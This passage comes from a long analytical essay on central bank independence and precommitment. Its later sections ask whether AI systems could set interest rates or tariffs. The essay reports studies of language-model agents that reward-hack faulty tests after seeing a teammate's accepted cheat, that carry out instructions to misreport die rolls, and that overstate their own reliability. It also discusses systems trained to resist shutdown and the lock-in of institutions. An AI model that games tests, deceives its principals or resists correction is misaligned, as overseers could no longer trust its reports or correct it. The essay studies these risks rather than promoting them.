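Central bankers can reply that somebody had to act. In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Tucker puts much of the blame on legislators, who know that officials will fill any gap they leave. He wants elected politicians to decide in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers, for instance by providing for a temporary extension. If an agency can act lawfully but in a way nobody foresaw, he thinks it should consult politicians first, as the European Central Bank should have done.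 Consultation gives a government a chance to press for other favours, so it is safer when both sides publish what they agreed.

### An aim that outlives its reasons

In a 2017 exchange with Tucker, Lawrence Summers questioned whether central bank independence still made sense. He argued that inflation that was too low had become the main problem, so there was less need to protect policy from politicians who wanted more inflation. Summers had co-written one of the early studies linking independence to low inflation.

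Tucker replied that politicians would also have struggled to support the economy after 2008. Low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote, and people would not have trusted a government not to inflate away its debts. Inflation had returned by 2021, and a country that had ended its central bank's independence in 2017 would have regretted it by then. Summers was among the first to warn of that inflation.

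The running example suggests why it can make sense to keep an arrangement that looks outdated. Appointing the banker with a weight of 0.1 lowers the expected loss by 1.74 a year while the government is tempted to inflate. If the temptation disappears, she raises the loss by 0.18 a year because she responds too weakly to shocks. The country should therefore keep her if it thinks the chance of temptation each year is above about 9 percent. But this calculation counts only inflation and output, not people's interest in deciding for themselves.

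### The late response to inflation in 2021

The three largest Western central banks all waited until inflation was far above 2 percent before they raised interest rates.

| Central bank | First increase | Latest annual inflation at the time | Later peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | December 2021 | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Federal Reserve | March 2022 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| European Central Bank | July 2022 | 8.6% | 10.6% |

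Waiting was partly defensible because energy prices had jumped, but officials also expected inflation to fall much sooner than it did. In August 2020, the Federal Reserve had announced that it would respond to low employment but not to high employment alone. This resembles Cukierman's case of a central bank that is concerned about slumps but not booms. Congress never voted on the change, and the Fed dropped it in 2025. Economists disagree about how much the change delayed the Fed's response to inflation.

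Elected politicians probably would not have acted sooner. Few called for higher interest rates in 2021, and in March of that year Congress approved $1.9 trillion of extra spending and tax relief. Instead of replacing Powell as chairman, President Biden nominated him for a second term in November 2021, and the Senate confirmed him the following May, with inflation above 8 percent. The episode is a better argument for letting elected bodies choose the bank's goals than for letting them set interest rates.

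### Whether a society binds itself or other people

Defenders of insulation often compare it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Law & Liberty's *The Court and the Fed* notes that commentators use the analogy for both the Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve. The philosopher Jon Elster applied it to constitutions in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), treating them as a way for a society to protect itself from its own future folly.

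In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with telling him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) examines how a constitutional convention can restrict later generations that never consented to it. As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure. If every vote could reopen the procedure, no decision would last. In *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's later book of the same name, St. John stresses that Holmes sees such limits as helping democracy work.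 For example, a rule that prevents a majority from cancelling the next election allows voters to change their minds later.

This defence fits an independent central bank less well than an election law, because a democracy can function while ministers set interest rates. But Tucker offers an argument close to Holmes's. A government that controls the money supply can use inflation to raise revenue that the legislature never approved, so an independent central bank protects the legislature's power to tax.

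The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison with Ulysses. Kis sets out two of Waldron's objections. Ulysses knew that he would be out of his mind when he heard the song, but an earlier and a later majority may both be calm and disagree. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, while judges have to interpret broad principles. This second objection also applies to central bankers, who use their own judgement.

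Time inconsistency weakens the first objection, because even a calm government with unchanged aims may need to bind itself. Unlike Ulysses, it needs other people to believe its promise. Kis replies to the second objection that members of parliament also use their own judgement, so the objection would condemn representative government as well. He cares whether citizens keep adequate control over the people they authorise.

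Waldron also suggests that a delay would be enough to guard against brief panics while leaving the final decision with the majority. He may be largely right about monetary policy, since a one-year delay protects people with one-year wage agreements. But it would do little for the owner of a power station or a thirty-year bond, so protecting long investments restricts later voters much more.

Whether a central bank binds its creators or other people depends on the law behind it. When Britain's Labour government gave up control of interest rates in 1997, it restricted itself before any later government, and a later Parliament can repeal the law by a simple majority. The European Central Bank is closer to Seip's description of binding others, because voters in one country cannot change its treaty alone. In both cases, workers who lose their jobs when the central bank fights inflation may never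 have agreed to the arrangement, even if the country as a whole gains.

*Ulysses Rebound*, a recent dissertation, argues that the objection to binding others is confused, because people often cannot control whether they are committed. That may explain how a law can commit a later government that never chose it, but the people burdened by the commitment can still ask whether it is fair.

### The accountability argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

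American judges argued over the same problem when the Supreme Court allowed presidents to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. At the hearing, the government's lawyer called such agencies "a headless fourth branch", according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy*.

The Supreme Court majority reasoned that officers answer to the people only through a president who can remove them. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The majority also argued that removal protection does not take politics out of an agency, because officers who no longer depend on the president tend to depend more on Congress.

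The inflation of the early 2020s supports the point about blame. Governing parties lost votes in nearly every rich democracy that held a national election in 2024, and rising prices were a common complaint. Voters punished politicians for inflation that independent central banks had been slow to fight. Yet the Federal Reserve is the only agency whose protection the Court has clearly preserved, and Hamilton himself wanted to prevent the government from directing the national bank.

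Sotomayor answered in her dissent that accountability to the president is only one of the values the Constitution protects, along with stable government and impartial decisions, and that officers who fear dismissal may become servile. She also argued that the commission was already accountable, because presidents chose its chair, influenced its budget and could remove commissioners for neglecting their duties, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. This is a good defence of the commission's democratic credentials, but the more an agency's policy follows elections, the less anyone can rely on its promises.

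She also uses the majority's reasoning about accountability against the Court. Voters could hold Congress and more than a dozen presidents responsible for accepting agencies of this kind, but unelected judges have now taken that choice away. The president is also less accountable than the majority suggests, because voters cast one vote on everything he does and cannot vote against him again once he is in his second term. Gorsuch, who joined the majority, agreed that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing", because presidents now control agencies that also make rules and judge disputes.

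### Tucker's conditions for legitimate delegation

Tucker would insulate an agency only if doing so makes policy promises more believable, the public broadly agrees on the agency's purpose, and the agency need not make big choices about distribution or basic values. He argues that the first condition is not enough because most of government has trouble making believable promises, so applying it alone could lead to unelected officials setting taxes.

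He adds conditions on how to delegate. After a public debate, the legislature should set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor. A clear goal also makes appointments less political, because a new official cannot easily substitute her own aims. A committee whose members each have one vote should make the decisions and publish the principles it will follow. It should restrict people's freedom no more than its goal requires, and explain enough for legislators to judge whether to keep the arrangement.

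The table applies the main conditions to three kinds of agency. The judgments about the goals of competition authorities and bank supervisors are Tucker's, and some other entries extend his reasoning.

| Condition | Central bank setting interest rates | Competition authority | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public agrees on the aim | Largely | Less clearly | On avoiding crises, but less on how much safety to pay for |
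| Politicians would be tempted to break the promise | Yes | Sometimes, to help a favoured company | Yes, to spare a failing bank or encourage lending |
| The goal is clear and outsiders can monitor it | Yes, with an inflation target | No | Usually not |
| Outsiders can judge the work as it happens | Mostly | Partly, from published decisions | Hardly, because much of it is secret |

The competition authority fails because its legal goals are so vague that someone other than the legislature has to choose the policy. Tucker gives the example of American judges, who decades ago replaced the Harvard School's suspicion of concentrated markets with the Chicago School's greater emphasis on efficiency. Elected representatives never made that choice. If a legislature could agree on what competition law is for, it could solve much of the problem by stating that purpose.

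A bank supervisor has a better claim to insulation, as the pressure on Edwin Gray over savings and loans showed. But American law requires the Federal Reserve only to protect the "safety and soundness" of banks, and supervisors insist that they cannot publish what they know about each bank. The public may not learn that supervisors did badly until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. He wants politicians to approve a standard for how severe a shock the financial system should be able to withstand. Published stress tests, which estimate how each large bank would cope with a deep recession, make it easier to check whether the system meets such a standard.

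Many central banks also supervise banks, and officials with two jobs may neglect the less visible one. Tucker would give each job its own committee, with most members serving on only one.

Even in setting interest rates, some central banks meet his conditions better than others. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target.

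### The British remit and open letters

Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the finance minister must define price stability at least once a year, in a public letter known as the remit. The inflation target has been 2 percent since December 2003. The bank's Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate, publishes its votes and answers questions from a parliamentary committee.

If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the minister explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and how long it expects the problem to last. This applies to low inflation too, as in early 2015, when inflation had fallen to 0.5 percent. Having to explain low inflation discourages the committee from being tougher on inflation than the government wants, as a central banker who cares only about inflation would be.

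The Bank of England first had to send a letter explaining a missed inflation target in 2007. In September 2021, after inflation passed 3 percent, Governor Andrew Bailey wrote that it would rise slightly above 4 percent and that the increase should be temporary. Inflation reached 11.1 percent a year later. The letter did not prevent the mistake, and no penalty followed, but it let anyone compare the forecast with what happened. A government that wanted to interfere would also have had to answer the bank's published reasons.

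The Treasury can issue an order overruling the bank in "extreme economic circumstances" if it thinks the public interest requires this. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. As in Lohmann's model, the government can act in an emergency but has to do so openly. No government used the power in the law's first 25 years.

A government could also raise the inflation target, say from 2 to 4 percent, and wage bargainers would allow for the change in their next agreements. Voters can therefore change their minds about inflation without making the bank's promises worthless to workers and firms. Lenders have less protection, because the repayment on a ten-year bond would buy about 18 percent less after ten years at 4 percent than after ten years at 2 percent. A government with large debts would therefore still have a reason to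 raise the target.

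## Whether an AI system could bind the people who appoint it

Every agency described so far depends on officials whom politicians can threaten or eventually replace. A government might instead give a decision, such as setting the interest rate or a tariff, to an AI system, so that neither that government nor its successors could influence the decision later. *SimFOMC*, a Blockworks newsletter article, already makes "the case for an all-AI FOMC", referring to the committee that sets American interest rates.

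An AI system has no career to protect and, unlike a fixed rule, can respond to events that nobody listed beforehand. In the running example, a system that followed the ideal rule exactly would do as well as a banker under Walsh's contract. A government that could set the system's aims directly would also not have to guess how much a banker cares about money. But the government could still interfere with the system after people had agreed on wages.

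### Programs that read each other

The idea of using a machine to make a promise believable predates today's AI. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace it to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked it out formally, with the example of two people who each decide whether to share disk space.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two people each get 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, she gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now suppose each person hands the choice to a computer program that can read the other's program. One such program shares if the two programs' texts are identical and refuses otherwise. If both people submit it, both get 3. If only one of them submits a different program, she gets at most 1, so neither has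 a reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could get if the others tried to minimize her payoff. As with reputation, many outcomes are possible, and the theory can't be used to predict which one people will reach. But this method, unlike reputation, works even if the players meet only once.

Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would stop two otherwise identical programs from sharing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program, which shares only if it finds a proof that the other program will share with it. Two such programs share if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*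 (2024) covers programs that simulate each other instead. With a small probability, they share without running the simulation, which keeps them from simulating each other forever. The same paper suggests that these games could describe people who design AI agents to act for them.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues listed several ways to make a commitment, including reputation, contracts and delegation to machines. They expected better algorithms and tamper-resistant hardware to let people delegate increasingly complicated commitments to machines, sometimes without a central authority to enforce them. They also noted that a commitment is usually much harder to construct when one party makes it alone and its terms depend on events. The ideal inflation rule is such a commitment, since the government makes it alone and it allows inflation to rise after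 a shock.

### A rival and a later self

Tennenholtz's players want to make binding commitments to a rival. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* calls this "conditional delegation", because each program's action depends on what the other player has submitted. A government that fears its own later choices has a different problem, which the disk-space example leaves out because nobody in it can change a program after submitting it. If one player could wait until the other's program was committed to sharing and then switch her own to refusing, she would get 4 instead of 3. The other player would foresee this, and cooperation would collapse.

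The players can rely on the computer to treat their submissions as final, but a government that lets an AI system set interest rates probably also controls the computer that runs it.

A government may promise low tariffs to a party that can retaliate or to one that cannot. Two countries could each let a program set their tariffs and keep them low as long as the other country's program did the same. If one government replaced its program, the other country's tariffs would rise at once, so the threat of retaliation would enforce much of the bargain. But a government may also promise low tariffs to a domestic company that is about to build a factory using imported parts. Once the factory is built, the company cannot retaliate if tariffs rise. Wage bargainers similarly cannot retaliate until their agreements expire.

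An AI system can bind the government that appoints it only if the system keeps to its assigned aim, outsiders can verify that it does, and the government would lose more by replacing the system than it would gain by breaking its promise.

### Keeping to the assigned aim

Language models can already imitate a committee of central bankers well. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) describes a simulation in which twelve AI agents, each given economic data and a description of a real member of the Federal Reserve's committee, discussed policy and voted. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated interest rate differed from the real one by an average of 0.08 percentage points. The agents were about as accurate on meetings after the model's training data ended, so they were probably not just recalling past decisions. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75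 percent accuracy for a similar simulation of the 2023 and 2024 meetings, the equivalent of 15 meetings out of 16.

However, a system can imitate a committee without pursuing the committee's aim. One that reproduced the Federal Reserve's decisions would have responded late to inflation in 2021, as the Fed did. The agents in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation also had committee members' recent speeches, which often reveal how the members will vote.

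Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments with different aims and members are more relevant to delegation. When they told the agents to care only about inflation during the price rises of 2021–22, the interest rate was only about 0.06 percentage points higher per meeting. In a separate scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, they replaced four of the twelve members with historical ones. The year-end rate was 1.68 points higher when those four were known for favouring tight policy than when they were known for favouring loose policy. This comparison overstates the gap, because the second effect built up over four meetings and the Federal Reserve's habit of moving in small steps limits the first. Still, the written aim seems to have mattered less than the descriptions of the members. A president normally needs eight years to fill four governors' seats, but someone with access to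 an AI committee could rewrite four descriptions in an afternoon.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also simulated a president who demanded a rate one percentage point below the current one. When the pressure affected only the chair's proposal, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate stayed at about 3.8 percent, partly because the simulated committee adopts its median member's preferred rate when a proposal fails. When the president made the demand publicly, the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points, although the demand contained no economic information and the agents had no jobs to lose. A public demand for a higher rate raised it by about as much.

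The agents were imitating people, who may well respond to pressure, and they ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer system instructed to ignore politicians might do better. But the experiment shows that removing career worries is not enough to make a decision immune to political pressure.

AI systems may also be more likely than people to carry out an improper order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. In one study, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report for them. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four language models complied 98 percent of the time and the fourth 79 percent. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying. Telling the models they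 were not permitted to misreport the rolls reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and reporting a false die roll is very different from setting interest rates. The comparison still shows a drawback of replacing officials with machines. An official who thinks an order is dishonest may refuse it despite some harm to herself, and this reluctance protects the public even where the law is weak.

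Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested newer models on programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass it. Agents running on one OpenAI model broke this rule 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. With the same model and instructions, 94 percent of agents broke it after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

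Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Replacing the agent worked better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for new agents that took over from them with only their written notes. Without an accepted cheat, the rate was 32 percent in both cases.

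Nobody has run this experiment on interest rates, but a central bank's system would have to read the record of past decisions. If that record showed the government accepting inflation above the target, the system might treat this as permission to allow more. Not every model has this problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A government would therefore need evidence about the particular model it planned to appoint, in the setting where it planned to use it.

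### Whether outsiders can check

An AI system has one clear advantage over a governor: outsiders could rerun its decisions to check whether pressure from the president had changed them. A central bank could publish the model, its instructions and the data it used, and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the decision. Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma that the more the programs knew about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. But they also note that outsiders can often only question a model, without seeing how it works inside.

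Even with full access, a modern AI system would be harder to read than Tennenholtz's program, which is a few lines long. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. Simple programs can also mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for each other to read, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive.

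Vaid found that agents with the same weights behaved differently depending on what they had read. An inspector who certified the weights and tested the system alone would have missed most of the cheating. Outsiders would need to know everything that reached the system before a decision, including messages from officials and records of earlier meetings.

Asking the system how reliable it is would not be enough either. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that are rewarded both for judging their own chances accurately and for acting without human approval. Suppose such a system has a 70 percent chance of getting a task right but may act alone only if it reports 90 percent. Under a common scoring method, the penalty for exaggerating is the square of the 0.2 overstatement, or 0.04. If the reward for acting alone is larger, training will favour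 exaggeration.

Outsiders could compare the reports with the results, but this takes time. Detecting an exaggeration half as large requires roughly four times as many decisions, and the Federal Reserve's committee meets only eight times a year. Lovén and colleagues suggest separating the roles as one solution. For example, a central bank could have an evaluator who gains nothing from the system's autonomy assess its reliability.

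The government's instructions also need to be clear enough to check. In other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose how a machine would report their die rolls, and the way they gave it instructions made a large difference.

| How participants reported the die rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for the machine | About 75% |
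| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. A finance minister might similarly hesitate to tell an AI system to "create surprise inflation before the election" but be willing to turn a dial from stability towards growth. A public numerical target would leave less room for this, as it does with human central bankers.

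### What it would cost to replace the system

In the running example, the government would gain 1.33 by overruling an AI system that followed the ideal rule, the same as it would gain by cancelling Walsh's contract. Switching the system off would be equivalent to dismissing the official. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same point about private users in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Even if developers modify an agent's weights so that it will carry out a promise, the user "could simply shut the agent down".

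Governments would have several other ways to interfere, some of them harder to notice than a dismissal.

| What the government does | Closest equivalent with a human official | How easily outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the system off and decides for itself | Overruling the central bank | Easily, unless the government hides who is deciding |
| Swaps it for another model | Dismissing the governor and appointing a new one | Easily, if the law requires an announcement |
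| Retrains it | None, since nobody can rewrite a governor's preferences | With difficulty |
| Edits its instructions | Changing the inflation target | Easily, if the instructions are public |
| Changes the data or messages it receives | Misleading or lobbying the governor | With difficulty |

Retraining is an especially difficult problem because a central bank would have good reasons to do it. Models become outdated quickly, and nobody would want to keep one for a governor's fourteen-year term. Every update would amount to a new appointment, which a government could use to make the system slightly more lenient. In the running example, raising the system's weight on output from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise average inflation from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. In Jensen's model, small changes like this are the ones a government always finds worth making.

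A replaced system also could not challenge its removal in court. Humphrey's executor, Slaughter and Cook could all challenge dismissals, but as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities. The law would have to give someone else the right to sue, such as the central bank's board or the holders of government bonds. Otherwise people might doubt that the system would last, and their doubts would reduce output even if the government never interfered with it. Doubts about whether a central banker will resist pressure have the same effect.

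Experiments with simpler programs suggest that delegation can help people stick to a plan. In a collective-risk game, members of a group contribute towards a shared target and risk a loss if they miss it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found that groups reached the target more often when members acted through programs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to commitment, because a program keeps its owner from changing course mid-game, perhaps out of anger at what others have done. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) found that even a badly chosen program can be better than playing directly and making mistakes.

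A participant in such a game cannot break into the experimenter's computer, so we can learn little from these results about a government that controls its own machines. Han and colleagues report that participants who could revise their programs still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing for themselves did. Delegation may therefore steady people somewhat even when they can undo it. But gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Voters might feel the same about interest rates, which would make it easier for a government to take back control of them.

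### Binding a government with a system that accepts shutdown

The tools that make AI agents safer can also make them easier to overrule. Chan and colleagues propose oversight layers, which let a person reject an agent's action, and rollbacks, which undo an action afterwards. Both are useful when an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it, but a government could use them to break its promise.

A system that obeys its current principal cannot bind that principal. If the government could order the system to create surprise inflation and the system would comply, people would expect 2 percent inflation, just as they would if the government made the decision itself. Developers could in theory train a system to resist such orders, but it would then be working against the people responsible for controlling it.

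A system that accepts shutdown need not carry out every order, though. It could keep to its published target when a minister asked for something else, yet let an authorised person switch it off. The minister would then have to end the arrangement openly, much as New Zealand's law required an override to be public. The commitment would come from whatever discouraged the minister from switching the system off, so the system would not need to resist shutdown.

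A law could make it harder for a government to override the system by specifying who may shut it down or change it, and how. It might require a vote of both houses of the legislature, or a public order that lapses after a few months. This would protect the system about as well as a human governor is protected in the same country. A government that already controls the courts and the legislature could change the law and appoint its own technicians.

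Dividing control of the system among several people would make secret changes harder. Cryptographic methods can split a digital key so that, for example, installing a new model requires the cooperation of any three of five holders. A government that could appoint or frighten three of them would control the system, so the key holders would need their own long terms and protection from removal. But their job would be narrower than a governor's. They would only approve or reject changes to the system, so politicians would have fewer occasions to press them and any interference would be easier to spot.

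Hardware could add a physical barrier if the computer ran only a model that the key holders had approved. But a government could leave the computer running and tell officials to ignore it. An interest rate takes effect only when the central bank's staff lend and borrow at that rate, and a tariff only when customs officers collect it. Chan and colleagues describe a related limit on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. These can transfer digital money when a condition is met, but they need a reliable source of information about the outside world. A system that sets interest rates would get much of that information from the government's own statisticians.

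A government could connect the system directly to the central bank's payments, so that no official had to carry out its decisions. That would make the government less likely to break its promise, but it could also remove the override that Lohmann's model relies on after a very large shock.

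## The costs of an AI system that cannot be overruled

Suppose a government overcomes these obstacles. Its AI system keeps to its assigned aim, outsiders can check this, and nobody can switch the system off, retrain it or ignore its decisions. In the running example, wage bargainers would then expect no inflation, and the expected loss would fall by 2 a year, from 6.67 under discretion to 4.67. But the country would lose several limits on power that exist automatically when people make the decisions.

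### Limits that come with human officials

Even the best-protected central banker eventually leaves office, and until then she can resign, admit a mistake or face questions from legislators.

| Limit on a human board | Does it apply to an AI system? | Could a law build it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms end | Only if someone sets an end date | Yes |
| Members die or retire | No, because people can copy the system onto new machines | Yes, by requiring a new model at intervals |
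| Members dissent or resign in protest | No | Partly, by having several models vote and publishing the votes |
| Arguments can persuade members | Only if the system takes arguments into account | Yes, but political pressure might then sway it too |
| Legislators can question members | Yes, but the answers may not explain the decision | Partly, by letting outsiders rerun decisions |
| Members can lose their jobs, reputations or liberty | No | No, only the people responsible for the system can |

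Openness to persuasion is especially hard to build in safely. A committee that has misjudged the economy can change its policy in response to new evidence, as the Federal Reserve did in 2022. An AI system open to argument might also respond to a president's demands, as Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated committee did. Its designers could tell it to ignore demands that contain no economic reasoning, but a minister who wants lower interest rates can nearly always offer an economic argument for them.

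Punishing an AI system is no easier. Developers could train it to avoid being switched off so that the threat of shutdown would deter it, but this would also give it a reason to resist control.

### Institutions that might never change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, could keep an institution pursuing the same aims for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill explains their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a government that dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution.

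The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then give the AGI the means to do so, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and watch for attempts to build disloyal robots. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The working copies might change as they learned, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

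Human institutions change partly because each generation replaces the last, and MacAskill calls death a natural brake on how long any set of values persists. They also change because rulers need the cooperation of many people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI than from people.

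The economist Robin Hanson disputes the argument in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software "consistently rots". His objection is weaker for an AI that can be reloaded from the original, because nobody can restore a city to an earlier state. But even a perfect copy might apply its constitution differently in a changed world, much as Vaid's identical agents behaved differently after reading different records. Hanson also doubts that one power will dominate the world. MacAskill thinks one country could use the same method within its borders, and that two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify the other's systems.

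A system also needs people or other machines to maintain it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) considers AI agents that run on a blockchain, a digital ledger that many separate computers maintain, and carry out their owners' wishes after the owners die. Each generation of operators has to choose to keep such an agent running, but no single operator can turn it off. A government system would have fewer and better-known operators, so it would be easier to stop.

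Replacing an old system with a better one creates another difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems will not help it override other countries' sovereignty. If those systems help to build their successors, each would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the guarantee. It is already hard to steer one system reliably, and presumably harder to steer many generations.

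These objections make permanent institutions less certain but don't rule them out. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he admitted that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since written a much fuller argument, but nobody can test a prediction about such long periods. MacAskill himself is not confident that such institutions will arise.

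An AI rate-setter would be far less powerful than MacAskill's enforcer, because it would not command soldiers or police. The danger could still grow if governments handed over many decisions one at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that each transfer could be reasonable on its own while together they weakened the institutions people use to challenge decisions. It distinguishes this from ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the aims and take back authority. It treats the loss of those abilities as a threat to humanity's future only if the loss is permanent.

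A promise can be believable without being as permanent as an AI system that cannot be overruled. For example, a promise of low inflation has to last only as long as the wage agreements and loans that depend on it.

### A wrong aim that nobody can correct

In the running example, the best average inflation rate is zero. If the system responds ideally to shocks but aims for the wrong average, it adds half the square of the error to the annual loss. An error of 2 percentage points adds 2, which cancels the benefit of delegation. An error of 3 points adds 4.5, leaving the country 2.5 a year worse off than if the government had kept the decision.

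Over thirty years, a system with the right aim would gain the country 60 compared with discretion. A system with a 3-point error in its aim would lose the country 75 if nobody could correct it, so appointing the system would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an error were below 44 percent. For a 6-point error, the chance would have to be below 11 percent. If the legislature could correct a 3-point error after three years without weakening people's trust in the system, the country would lose 7.5 in those three years and gain 54 in the next twenty-seven. Appointing the system would then be worthwhile even if the 3-point error were certain.

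An aim can also start out right and become wrong. Countries that left the gold standard early in the Great Depression generally recovered sooner than those that stayed on it. They could leave because people ran the system. If a machine that nobody could overrule had been set to maintain the gold standard, they would have had to stay on it.

Experts can also agree on an aim and all be wrong. Many economists in the mid-1960s believed that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting more inflation, and an AI system built then to set interest rates would probably have acted on that belief. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about morality, observing that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's and that many people would have seen no problem. Present-day values may have defects that are just as hard to notice. MacAskill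 told the podcast host Wiblin in February 2026 that this is a reason not to make today's best guesses permanent.

Making an AI system's goals hard to change can also remove a safeguard if the system is faulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that researchers often consider the ability to modify a system's goals essential for preventing accidents, and that a permanent guarantee would deliberately suppress that ability. The same technology could also lock in malicious principles.

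### Blocked recourse and extortion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It can help people cooperate, but it can also prevent recourse in a crisis and make threats more effective. For example, ransomware works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment.

A government could use a tariff-setting system for extortion. Suppose a trade war would cost country A 3 and country B 5, and A threatens to start one unless B makes a concession that would cost B 2. B can refuse, because A would hurt itself by carrying out the threat. But if A has a system that will start the trade war automatically unless B gives in, B does better to give in and lose 2 instead of 5. B's best defence is to install a system that never makes concessions before A installs its own. If each country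 installs its system before learning about the other's, the trade war begins and costs them 8 in total, although neither government wants it. Hammond and colleagues warn of such a "commitment race".

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

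The British plane shows that a power to overrule a machine is useful only if people are willing to use it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that people become less willing as the machine improves, because a better machine is harder to second-guess. If an AI rate-setter had performed well for ten years, a finance minister might hesitate to overrule it even when it was making a serious mistake.

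Hammond and colleagues recommend limiting where AI systems may make binding commitments and keeping people involved when the stakes are high. They also suggest designing systems that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. But they recognise that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments and companies a reason to remove people from the decision. This conflict between credibility and human control is worse for threats than for a promise of low inflation, since people who rely on that promise usually need protection for only a limited time.

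### Who answers for the decision

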